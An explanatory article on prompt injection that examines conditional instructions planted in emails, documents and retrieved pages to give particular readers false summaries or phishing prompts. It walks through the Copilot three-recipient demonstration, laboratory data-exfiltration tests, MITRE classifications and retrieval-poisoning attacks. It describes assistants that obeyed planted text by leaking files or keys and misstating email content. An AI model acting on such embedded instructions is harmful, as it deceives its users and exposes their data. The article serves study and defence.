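# Conditional instructions in prompt injection, and their use for targeted misinformation and phishing through AI assistants

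## How does text in an email or web page come to steer an AI assistant?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot use language models to handle people's questions, files and mail. Much of the text an assistant reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in an email or web page. Usually these instructions apply to everyone whose assistant reads them. A conditional instruction applies only if a stated condition holds, such as the user having a certain name or making a certain kind of request. Attackers could use either kind to give users a false summary or for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Both kinds exploit the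 way an assistant assembles the text it gives the model before answering.

### What happens when a user asks for a summary

Suppose a user opens an email from a supplier and types "summarise this email". The application sends the model much more than those three words. It starts with the system instructions, written in advance by the company running the assistant, which set out what the assistant is for, what it must avoid and which tools it can use. It may add details about the user, such as a name and an employer, and memories stored from earlier conversations. It then adds the request and the text of the email. Everything the model receives when it answers is called the context.

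*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an application attaches a web page's text to the user's instruction and sends the combined text to the model. The model processes it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time.

The email has to influence the summary, or the summary would be useless. Microsoft makes the more general point that the reason to put any text in the input is to influence the output. The summary should change if the supplier writes that delivery has moved to Thursday, but it should not omit the price increase just because the supplier writes that any summary of the email must leave it out. Both are ordinary English sentences, a few lines apart in the same sequence, and the model has been trained extensively to follow instructions written in English.

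Developers usually use special tags to divide the text a model reads into roles, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. There are separate roles for system instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's own replies, and a "tool" role for outside material such as web pages. Each role carries a degree of authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use tool text as information without following any instructions in it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's version of this ranking, the Chain of Command, which gives every instruction an authority level that determines which one the model should follow when instructions conflict.

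These roles began as a formatting trick. Early models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. People learned to get a reply by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that the software inserts and users cannot write. The tags are still part of the text the model reads. Training determines how closely the model follows the ranking of the roles, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

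### Why the model has no dependable boundary between data and instructions

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as code.

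Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for a way to call a model with the instructions in one field and the material to work on in another. A reader then pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that text in the input field could still hijack the model. By April 2023 Willison had added a note saying the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the language model architecture of the time.

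Text in an email or web page can steer an AI assistant because the underlying language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour some text, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model inherently confusable, so the sensible aim is to limit how often it goes wrong and how much damage follows. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack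 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how far role tags fail in practice by examining models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then relabelled text that real users had written in 200 conversations as tool output. If the tags governed how the model represented the text, the classifier's estimate that it came from a user should have dropped to about zero. Across four models the estimate stayed between 76% and 88%, because the text still sounded like a user and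 this affected the models' representation more than the tag did.

The same measurement predicted how often an attack succeeded. In a laboratory test, Ye and colleagues gave an assistant web pages to summarise, in which they had planted a command to send out a private file. The command carried no condition, and only the wording around it varied. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most.

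This is good evidence for a mechanism, though the four models are mid-sized and the result may not hold for the largest ones. A model that lacks this boundary can still ignore some commands it reads. In another of the paper's tests, a plain fake user command in a web page succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without reliably working out who was speaking, which would explain why unfamiliar attacks succeeded much more often.

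Text can steer an assistant even when no attacker wrote it. Real documents are full of to-do notes, formatting hints and leftover system messages, and a model can mistake these for instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) treats this harmless text as a frequent cause of failure.

### The same sentence as command and as attack

Deleting the instructions in an email to prevent prompt injection would break the assistant, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking for the completed report to be sent to an address printed below. If the user has asked for a summary, the line is part of the document's content, and the assistant should not send the report. If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate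 command, and the assistant should follow it.

Whether an email is an attack also depends on who sent it. A request for details of a planned share offering may be routine if it comes from a colleague but an attack if it comes from anyone else. Chang and colleagues conclude that nobody can classify an injection from its wording alone. They judge each case by considering together the planted text, the task the user authorised, and the system that handles both, including which sources it trusts.

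This limits what any filter that reads only the incoming email can do. It also means that users make the assistant easier to steer when they delegate more. "Summarise this" gives the sender no authority over what the assistant does next, but "Deal with whatever this email asks for" gives the sender a good deal, and the assistant then has to judge which of the sender's requests the user would have wanted.

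### Direct and indirect injection

The first well-known prompt injections were unconditional and involved no third party. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a publicly available model and then OpenAI's leading language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence included an instruction to disregard the model's directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. Within the week, members of the public were playing pranks on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

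In both cases the person typing was the attacker, which makes the injection direct. Indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the assistant reads, such as an email or web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, and on test applications of their own. They also warned that an assistant could give wrong summaries of documents, emails or search results to a user who takes it to be impartial.

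With indirect prompt injection, the user goes from being the attacker to being the victim (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). A direct attacker has to type each attempt, whereas a single poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

### What an attacker can and cannot control

An attacker who works through an email writes one part of the context and none of the rest.

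| Part of the context | Who supplies it | Can an outside attacker usually write it? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company running the assistant | No |
| User details | The user's account and settings | No, though an attacker may know some of them |
| Request | The user | No, though an attacker can often guess it |
| Email, web page or document | Whoever sent, published or shared it | Yes |
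| Stored memories | The assistant, from earlier conversations | Not directly |

The "yes" row includes many kinds of content. Microsoft counts shared documents, the data that tools return, and any images, audio and video the model accepts. The "no" rows have exceptions. For example, Chang and colleagues consider an attacker inside the organisation, whose email the system labels as trusted because it comes from an internal address.

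An ordinary outside attacker has to finish the payload, the planted text that carries the instructions, before the user asks anything. The attacker doesn't know who will open it or why. The recipient may want a summary, a draft reply or a list of deadlines, or may never use the assistant at all. Conditions appeal to attackers partly because they let text written in advance depend on facts that only the finished context will contain.

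The user and the model may not receive the same text, because an application can pass the model words that the screen does not show. Greshake and colleagues found that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser acted on unconditional instructions that a visitor to the page could not see. A user can therefore read an email, find nothing odd, and still receive a manipulated summary.

### Attack success rate and utility

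An instruction planted in the context may have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes between the presence of an injection and the success of an attack. An injection is present when the input contains the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds only when the model follows that instruction in place of the user's task. Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), for example, uses the fraction of test prompts in which the model follows the injected instruction.

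The attack success rate has to be read alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks the assistant still completes with a defence in place. A defence that refused to open any email would reduce both to zero. Suppose a tester has 200 emails that contain planted instructions and 100 ordinary ones. With no defence, the assistant follows 30 of the planted instructions and handles 95 of the ordinary emails correctly. With a defence, it follows 4 and handles 80. The attack success rate falls from 15% to 2%, but utility also falls, from 95% to 80%.

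Published attack success rates for recent models are low, though indirect attacks succeed more often than direct ones. In OpenAI's tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that later model as significantly more robust. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor.

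Those results are evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts, including OpenAI's remark, quoted by ITPro, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but they do not refute them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair random sample of attacks, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, which would be enough for an attacker who sends email in bulk. The choice of test cases matters even more. Chang and colleagues reviewed nine widely used collections of test attacks and found that most concentrate on unconditional instructions, so a low attack success rate may be weak evidence of how a model handles an instruction that takes effect only for a particular reader or request.

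## What makes an injected instruction conditional?

Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections by nine properties, including conditionality, which is whether the planted text makes the requested behaviour depend on an explicit condition. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice. An attacker could plant an unconditional instruction to send a copy to the attacker's address, and an assistant that obeyed would send it straight away. The attacker could instead tell the assistant to send the copy only if the user asks to pay the invoice. An assistant that obeyed would then send nothing when asked for the summary, but would send the copy if the user asked to pay later in the same session.

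### The parts of a conditional instruction

Suppose someone emails a company's whole staff about a new benefits website and plants an instruction for any AI assistant that reads the email. Under this instruction, if the user works in payroll, the summary should say they must confirm their password today. Otherwise, the assistant should summarise the email as usual. The instruction has an activation condition (the user works in payroll), a behaviour if the condition holds (stating the false deadline) and a behaviour if it does not (giving the ordinary summary).

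Attackers can leave out the last part, which says what to do when the condition isn't met. Chang and colleagues count an instruction as conditional with or without it. If it is missing and the condition isn't met, the assistant will normally just do what the user asked.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides the text differently, separating the condition word, such as "if" or "when", from the trigger, which is the fact or event that must occur. The other parts are the harmful behaviour and, optionally, some persuasion to make the model comply. The paper uses "payload" for the harmful behaviour alone, although the word usually means the whole planted text.

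Under Chang and colleagues' rule, an injected instruction is conditional if the planted text, considered apart from the user's request, makes the harmful behaviour depend on something still undecided. The word "if" does not settle this. An instruction to do one thing after another is unconditional, because it only puts the steps in order. An instruction is also unconditional if the text itself has already settled the condition. For example, one entry in a public competition for testing AI assistants told the assistant to cancel a medical appointment whenever the answer to a question was minus one, then asked it to work out zero minus one. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models that Chang and colleagues used to label attacks automatically, labelled this conditional. They labelled it unconditional themselves, because the answer could only be minus one.

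They accept that someone who counted every explicit "if" would label the case differently. The stricter rule is more useful for studying targeted attacks because a condition that always holds does not distinguish one reader from another.

### Why a condition can misfire

An ordinary computer program can check whether a condition is true and run different commands depending on the result. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested an attack that works this way. A chat template is a small program, supplied with a downloadable model, that arranges each conversation into the format the model expects. The researchers altered templates so that they searched the user's latest message for a specific phrase and added hidden instructions only if they found it.

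The check was exact, but the model did not always follow the hidden instructions once they were in its context. Attempts to make it output web addresses chosen by the attacker succeeded a little over 80% of the time.

The condition in an injected instruction is part of the text in the model's context. Someone who plants it in an email has no program to check whether it is met, so the model has to interpret it while writing its answer.

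This can go wrong in two ways. The model may fail to act for a user the attacker wanted to reach, perhaps because it ignores the planted text or because the context doesn't show where the user works. It may also act for a user the condition was meant to exclude, which is a false trigger. If the context places the user in "people operations", it may be unclear whether that counts as payroll, and two employees may share a name. A model may even adopt the requested behaviour while largely ignoring the condition.

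Szczepaniak and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a laboratory test with seven models and 896 conditional instructions. Each trial had two turns. In the first, the assistant read the planted text while carrying out an ordinary request. In the second, the user sent a harmless message that met the condition. An assistant that applied the condition perfectly would never take the harmful action in the first turn.

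Grok-4.20 came close to this, acting in 0.3% of trials before the condition held and 33.9% afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, acted in 10.3% of trials before and 12.8% afterwards. It obeyed 13.4% of the same goals at once when they were given as plain commands, so adding a condition held back only a few of its responses.

Success also varied with the kind of condition. Grok-4.20 acted on the injected instruction in 59.6% of trials when the condition was a sign-off such as "thanks", but in no more than 19.3% for either of the other two kinds the researchers tried. If the conditions had been written in code, all three kinds would have been equally reliable.

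### What a condition can depend on

Chang and colleagues list the user's request, the user's identity and the state of the system as possible subjects of a condition. It helps to treat later replies as a separate subject, because they do not exist when the assistant first reads the text. It also helps to add conditions about whether the reader is a machine.

| What the condition depends on | Invented example | When the answer is available |
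|---|---|---|
| The reader's identity or role | The user works in payroll | Before the user asks anything |
| The type or topic of the request | The user asks for a list of deadlines | When the user makes the request |
| A later reply | The user thanks the assistant | One or more messages later |
| The state of the system | It is the last week of the quarter | Whenever the assistant can check it |
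| Whether the reader is a machine | An AI system is reading the text | As soon as an assistant reads it |

A condition on the user's identity works only if the relevant fact is in the context. The attacker may know that a recipient is the finance director, but the model can use this only if the application supplies the user's job title or the text mentions it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used such a condition in a 2024 demonstration on Microsoft Copilot. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that attackers could single out a chief executive or a particular company, but they tested only conditions met by a later message.

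Conditions on the user's request are easier to satisfy because the request is always in the context. In the laboratory attacks in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), benign, everyday requests triggered the planted rules. One rule made the assistant add an outside account to the invitation whenever the user created a calendar event, and another made it copy the user's emails to an outside account.

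Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration on a real command-line application that used text planted in one cell of a spreadsheet. When the user asked about a particular customer, the answer leaked information from other rows. The researchers also point out that a condition on the topic keeps the manipulation relevant to the user's conversation. A false payment deadline would look strange in an answer about holiday dates but ordinary in one about invoices.

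A condition on the user's later reply can be very broad. In a Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstration that Chang and colleagues classify as conditional, the assistant asked whether its summary had been helpful, and either a positive or negative answer met the condition. Such a condition delays the injected behaviour but excludes few users.

System state includes the date, the available tools and whether confidential material has entered the context. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lists timed events and tool output among its triggers, along with keywords and the role assigned in a conversation.

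An injected instruction may apply only if an AI system is reading it. A person who came across it in an email could ignore it, but every assistant would meet the condition, so it doesn't distinguish one assistant's user from another's. A condition that names a type of application is narrower. Szczepaniak and colleagues give the example of one that holds only for coding assistants.

### Attacks that resemble conditional instructions

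Whether an instruction is conditional is separate from when it takes effect. An instruction that depends on the reader's job can take effect in the first summary. An instruction to wait for the next message delays the behaviour for everyone but barely narrows who is targeted. An attack can also unfold in stages without any condition. In one demonstration against the coding assistant Devin, one web page made the assistant share its files on a local server, and a second made it open that server to the internet. Chang and colleagues classify this attack as unconditional because neither page made its instruction depend on anything.

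An attacker who gets an instruction into an assistant's persistent memory can affect later conversations, whether or not the instruction is conditional. Chang and colleagues found no explicit condition in one collection of memory attacks, Sleeper Memory, while the attacks in another, Trojan Hippo, stay inactive until the user makes a related request.

Hidden instructions may or may not be conditional. Of the six public demonstrations that Chang and colleagues examined, the two conditional attacks were visible, and the only hidden attack had no condition.

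It is hard to tell what the condition contributes in studies that combine these features. Atta and colleagues define their attack category as encoded, delayed and conditionally triggered text in memory, document stores or tool output. They ran 1,700 test cases on five models and report that up to 49% succeeded on the less protected systems. Some tests used fake tools, and others used disguised or stored text. The 49% figure is evidence that this mix of attacks can work, but it is not a success rate for conditional instructions.

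A search system can direct an injected instruction to certain users even when the instruction contains no condition. Many workplace assistants search a company's documents and give the model the few that seem relevant. If an attacker plants an unconditional instruction in a document about parental leave, it will mostly reach people who ask about parental leave. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes planted text that stays inactive until a search system indexes it or a user asks an assistant about it. The effect resembles a condition on topic, but the model has no condition to evaluate. Once the model receives the document, the instruction applies to every user.

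Other conditions are trained into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers call these backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes several that were trained into a mid-sized model for testing. One made the model give politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A trained condition can also be a matter of degree. Another backdoor was more likely to activate the stronger the racist language in the prompt was.

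To the user, these examples look much like conditional instructions, but the attacker needs far more access because someone has to alter the model or its training data. A conditional instruction requires only an email that the assistant will read. Deleting that email removes the instruction, unless the assistant has stored it, but doesn't remove a backdoor.

A website can also recognise AI visitors and send them a different page from the one people see. The server then applies the condition before the model receives anything, so the page it sends may contain an unconditional instruction, or false information with no instruction at all. An investigator could find a conditional instruction by reading the text that the assistant received, but would have to request the page in different ways to discover that a server was switching pages.

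### How MITRE ATLAS classifies these attacks

Security teams often describe attacks using shared catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes one for attacks on AI systems, called *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020). Two entries added on 4 November 2025 overlap with conditional instructions. MITRE rates the maturity of both entries as "Demonstrated" and the maturity of prompt injection as a whole as "Realized".

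MITRE's *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002) covers prompt injections set off by a user action or an event in the victim's environment. The planted text need not state a condition. For example, if an assistant automatically processes every incoming email, an email containing an unconditional instruction fits the entry because its arrival sets off the injection, even though the instruction would apply to any recipient. A related entry, *Activation Triggers* (AML.T0084.002), covers attackers finding out which keywords or events start an assistant working. The assistant's configuration determines those triggers, whereas the attacker writes the condition in a conditional instruction.

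MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* (AML.T0094) is the closer match. It describes planting instructions for the AI system to follow in response to a future event, such as a particular keyword or the next interaction. The stated purpose is to avoid detection or get past security controls, some of which restrict an assistant only while it handles untrusted text.

A keyword that the user may or may not type is a condition in Chang and colleagues' sense. The next interaction is a condition only in a weak sense, because nearly every user will send another message. The entry also leaves out conditions that already hold when the assistant opens the email. In the benefits example, the user already works in payroll when the email arrives, so the false deadline can appear in the first summary without any future event. The attack would fit "Triggered", since the request for a summary sets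 it off, but the label would not show that it targeted payroll staff. Counting incidents under either heading would therefore give a poor estimate of how many attacks were conditional.

### Hit rate and false-trigger rate

Measuring how well a conditional instruction works requires two rates rather than a single attack success rate, because the model can make two kinds of error. The hit rate is the share of cases where the condition holds in which the planted behaviour appears. The false-trigger rate is the same share for cases where the condition does not hold. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' test, Grok-4.20 had a hit rate of 33.9% after the condition was met and a false-trigger rate of 0.3% before it was met.

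Suppose an email reaches 1,000 employees, all of whom ask their assistant for a summary. The condition names 5 of them, so it should exclude the other 995. If the hit rate is 60%, an average of 3 intended readers will see the planted result. The average number of unintended readers who see it will be 995 times the false-trigger rate. An unconditional instruction that worked 60% of the time would affect an average of 600 people.

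| Invented case | Intended readers affected (of 5) | Other readers affected (of 995) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, 1% false-trigger rate | 3 | About 10 | About 13 |
| Condition, 0.1% false-trigger rate | 3 | About 1 | About 4 |
| No condition | 3 | 597 | 600 |

Even with a false-trigger rate of 1%, most people who see the planted result are people the attacker meant to exclude, because the excluded group is so much larger than the target group. With these numbers, unintended readers outnumber intended ones whenever the rate is above about 0.3%.

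The attacker's chance of staying unnoticed therefore depends mainly on the false-trigger rate. Raising the hit rate from 60% to 100% would add only 2 affected readers, while cutting the false-trigger rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9 unintended readers, who are also more likely to find the result odd. A warehouse worker who reads about an urgent payroll task may ask a colleague, whose summary probably won't include it. If readers' results were independent, the chance that no unintended reader saw the planted text would be about 37% at a false-trigger rate of 0.1%, and about 1 in 22,000 at 1%.

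This depends on the target group being small. If the condition covered half the staff, the same 60% and 1% rates would give 300 intended readers and 5 unintended ones. The hit rate would then largely determine how noticeable the attack was.

The rates that Szczepaniak and colleagues measured give some idea of how much the outcome depends on the model, although they tested conditions about a later message, and the behaviours were harmful actions rather than summaries. With Grok-4.20's rates, the email to 1,000 staff would affect about 2 intended readers and 3 others. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, naming the intended readers would be pointless, because the email would affect fewer than 1 of them on average and about 102 others.

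Backdoors can be more selective. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports laboratory tests of speech-recognition models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to one particular person's voice. The hit rate was 90.2% for the main target, the actor Judi Dench, and between 49.9% and 67.7% for four other people. The false-trigger rate was 0.0% for three of those four and 0.8% for the other. An attacker who can only plant text in an email cannot train the model to recognise a target.

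An average across many attacks is also a poor guide to any one email. Grok-4.20's 0.3% corresponds to about 3 early activations among 896 different planted instructions. An attacker who sends the same text to 1,000 people is using only one such instruction, and the recipients' assistants may all respond to it in much the same way. That text might never misfire, or it might misfire for a large share of the recipients. To estimate its false-trigger rate, a tester would have to run the same email many times with the details and requests of readers the condition should exclude.

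## Can one message give different readers different answers?

In early 2024 Johann Rehberger sent one email to three people, and Microsoft 365 Copilot gave each of them a different answer about it. The email contained a separate conditional instruction for each named reader. The demonstration used a live product, the assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Teams and its other office software. Answers can also differ because readers ask different things, or because a search finds the planted text for one question but not for another.

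### One email, three recipients

*Who Am I?*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the test. The email came from an account called "AI Tester" and consisted mainly of a biography of Albert Einstein. It also contained instructions for three recipients it identified by name, Rehberger and two friends. The three then met on a video call and asked Copilot to analyse the email, using the versions in Microsoft's Edge browser and Teams.

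Rehberger got a greeting from "Copirate", a false persona, in the words the email specified. The second recipient got a notice that the message was for someone else and that access was denied. Only the third recipient got a summary, but it replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, named in the biography, with the University of Washington, which it placed in Zurich. Copilot began that answer with a rather long explanation of its task, which might have alerted a careful reader.

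The third result is the most relevant to misinformation. A pirate greeting is obviously wrong, and someone who can't open an email will probably complain. But someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading the email has little reason to check which university the email mentions.

Rehberger compares the technique to "whoami", a command that prints the name of the current account. Intruders often run it first after breaking into a computer, to find out whose account they have reached. Both attacks depend on identifying the victim, but an intruder who runs "whoami" sees the answer and can then decide what to do. Rehberger instead had to write all three outcomes in advance and rely on Copilot to pick the right one.

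Willison (2024) called this a new variant of prompt injection in *Who Am I?*, a 3 March post that links to Rehberger's. Rehberger had reported it to Microsoft to raise awareness, though he accepted that the company could do little about it. Microsoft replied that the issue did not need an immediate fix, so Copilot's disclaimer about incorrect content remained the main protection.

### What the assistant knows about its user

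The conditions worked because the application put the user's name, job title and manager in Copilot's context. The model only had to match a name in the email with the name of the person asking.

A condition is more useful to an attacker when many people read the same copy of a message, as with a shared document, a mailing list or a web page. If the attacker knows each target's name and address, separate emails would work instead. A condition also helps when the attacker knows the target's position but not who holds it. One of Rehberger's examples is an instruction that applies only if the user has a manager's job title. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) imagines a phishing message that activates only when the chief executive looks at the email. An email to a company's general enquiries address might pass through several hands before reaching anyone so senior, and the phishing instruction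 would stay inactive until then.

Rehberger reported no test of either condition. Both would probably be less reliable than a name, because job titles are vaguer.

Other assistants hold similar details. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in which a website obtained the user's name, home city and employer. An attacker could have made an instruction depend on any of these, but the website's server showed the planted text to any visitor that identified itself as Claude, regardless of who the user was. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links it finds in the pages it fetches.

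### How much the demonstration proves

Each recipient met one of the email's three conditions and failed the other two. The published results are therefore three hits out of three and no false triggers in six opportunities. With so few trials, a fairly unreliable attack could produce the same results. If the true hit rate were 37%, three hits in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Six opportunities would pass without a false trigger about as often if the false-trigger rate were 39%.

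Even these figures may be generous. They treat the results as independent, and Rehberger published one result per person without giving the number of attempts. The email also had an instruction for each of its three recipients, so the test did not show what happens to a reader the email does not mention. In a real attack, almost every reader would be in that group.

The set-up was favourable in other ways. The conditions were exact names, the instructions were visible and mostly harmless, and all three people deliberately asked Copilot about the email, which a real recipient might never do.

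Even so, the demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, because each answer closely matched the instruction for that reader. A difference between answers alone would have been much weaker evidence. Permiso, a security company, tested a planted instruction with three ways of summarising an email in Copilot: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. They behaved like different products with different safeguards, and the button sometimes flagged the email and sometimes summarised it. Two colleagues could therefore get different answers about the same email because they clicked in different places. Rehberger's recipients also used more than one version of Copilot, but that wouldn't explain why the University of Washington appeared only in the summary for the reader whose instruction included it.

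Copilot has changed a lot since then. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, from August 2024, reports that the data-stealing attacks Rehberger had disclosed to Microsoft that January and February no longer worked, although prompt injection was still possible. The post mentions that such an attack could include a condition naming a particular user, but does not demonstrate this.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from 2026, describes later attacks on several versions of Copilot. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws they used. When Rehberger retried one of the attacks on the consumer version, Copilot consistently blocked the document. According to the post, more than 80 Microsoft products are called Copilot, and their tools and safeguards differ. Anyone repeating the Einstein test would have to say which product they used.

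Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-recipient test on a current assistant. The nearest recent evidence comes from Szczepaniak and colleagues, who tried conditional instructions on nine live products in August 2026, including OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. In 30 trials per product, the attacks succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% for unconditional versions. Current assistants can evidently still act on a planted condition, but the condition in these trials was always a word in the user's next message. A condition based on the user's name would probably work at least some of the time on an assistant that knows who its user is, but the success rate could be very different, since some kinds of condition work far better than others.

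### Conditions on what the reader asks

*Who Am I?* also lists conditions that depend on what the user asks for, such as one behaviour for a summary and another for a translation. Rehberger gave these as examples and reported no results for them. The translation condition could be more harmful, because someone who needs a translation usually can't check it against the original.

Rehberger's later demonstrations on live products did use such conditions. In the August 2024 attack, the planted text took effect when the user asked for a document's key points. Copilot then looked up an email from the previous day and put its contents into a link. One of the 2026 attacks, on Copilot in Edge, started when the user asked for a summary. These conditions do little to select victims, since most people want a summary or a list of key points from a long document.

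A condition on the subject of the question can be much narrower. In the spreadsheet demonstration, the instruction applied only to questions about one named customer, so someone who asked about a different customer in the same file would not trigger it. Chang and colleagues classify this as content-only manipulation, because the assistant only answered the question.

Such a condition does not depend on who the reader is, but the subject of a question can suggest who is asking. The person who asks about a customer is often the person who handles that customer's account. An attacker who knows employees' roles could therefore target one of them even if the assistant had no information about its user.

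Chang and colleagues also ran a laboratory test on a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They started with 40 test attacks, all of which had failed. Another model rewrote each attack to make it conditional, relate it to the topic of the user's request, and limit its effect to the content of the assistant's answer or the details the assistant passed to a tool. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The condition may not explain these successes, because the other two changes could have made the attacks more effective by themselves. A model may be more likely to report a wrong figure in an answer the user requested than to send a file to a stranger.

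### When a search decides who receives the instruction

Assistants that search a company's documents before answering use a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The application converts the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then scores every document against the question, usually by cosine similarity:

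sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, and the score runs from −1 to 1. The application passes the K highest-scoring documents to the model, where K might be five. A planted document d therefore reaches the model for a question q only if

sim(E(q), E(d)) > s(q),

where E gives a text's embedding and s(q) is the score of the K-th best genuine document. This inequality acts as the activation condition. For the planted document about parental leave, with K set to five, the scores might be:

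| Invented question | Planted document's score | Fifth-best genuine document's score | Does the model receive the planted document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much parental leave can I take? | 0.81 | 0.76 | Yes |
| How do I book a day's holiday? | 0.70 | 0.78 | No |
| Who repairs laptops? | 0.22 | 0.69 | No |

The attacker has limited control over this comparison, because s(q) depends on the company's other documents, which an outsider usually can't see.

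Getting planted text retrieved is harder than many laboratory tests assume. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the spreadsheet study's, tested this on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions and planted one document per question. Documents containing only the attacker's instructions never reached the top five results. When the researchers added a few words tailored to the question, the documents almost always reached the top five in most collections, and usually did so more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones.

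Whether the planted document got through depended on how strongly genuine documents competed with it. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.75 on average when the planted one got through, and as much as 0.82 when it did not. A company with several good pages on parental leave should therefore be harder to attack on that subject than a company with none.

The tailoring also depended on knowing which embedding model the target used. Text prepared with one small model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. The near-perfect results are hit rates, which measure how often each document came up for the question it was written for. An attacker who wanted to reach only certain people would also need to know how often the document came up for other questions.

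A planted email could cause harm just by being retrieved, even if it stated no condition. In one of the team's laboratory tests, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email led GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to send out the user's login keys in about 80% of trials.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) describes two retrieval attacks that researchers developed in 2024, Phantom and AgentPoison. Both planted documents designed to take effect when a chosen trigger appeared in the user's question. Other work in 2024 extended the trigger from particular words to meanings, and work in 2025 extended it to controversial topics.

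A related attack, PoisonedRAG, targets a particular question. According to *TRIS* (2026), each of its planted documents has one part that gets it retrieved and another that steers the answer, and five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Later versions need fewer documents or are harder to detect. Many earlier attacks copied the target question into the planted document, which makes them easy to filter out. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this and still reports a high average success rate across seven defences.

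These were all laboratory tests. Some of the planted documents contained false information but no instructions, and those cases are not prompt injection because the assistant is only repeating what it found. The effect on readers is much the same, since people who ask the targeted question get the false answer and everyone else gets a normal one.

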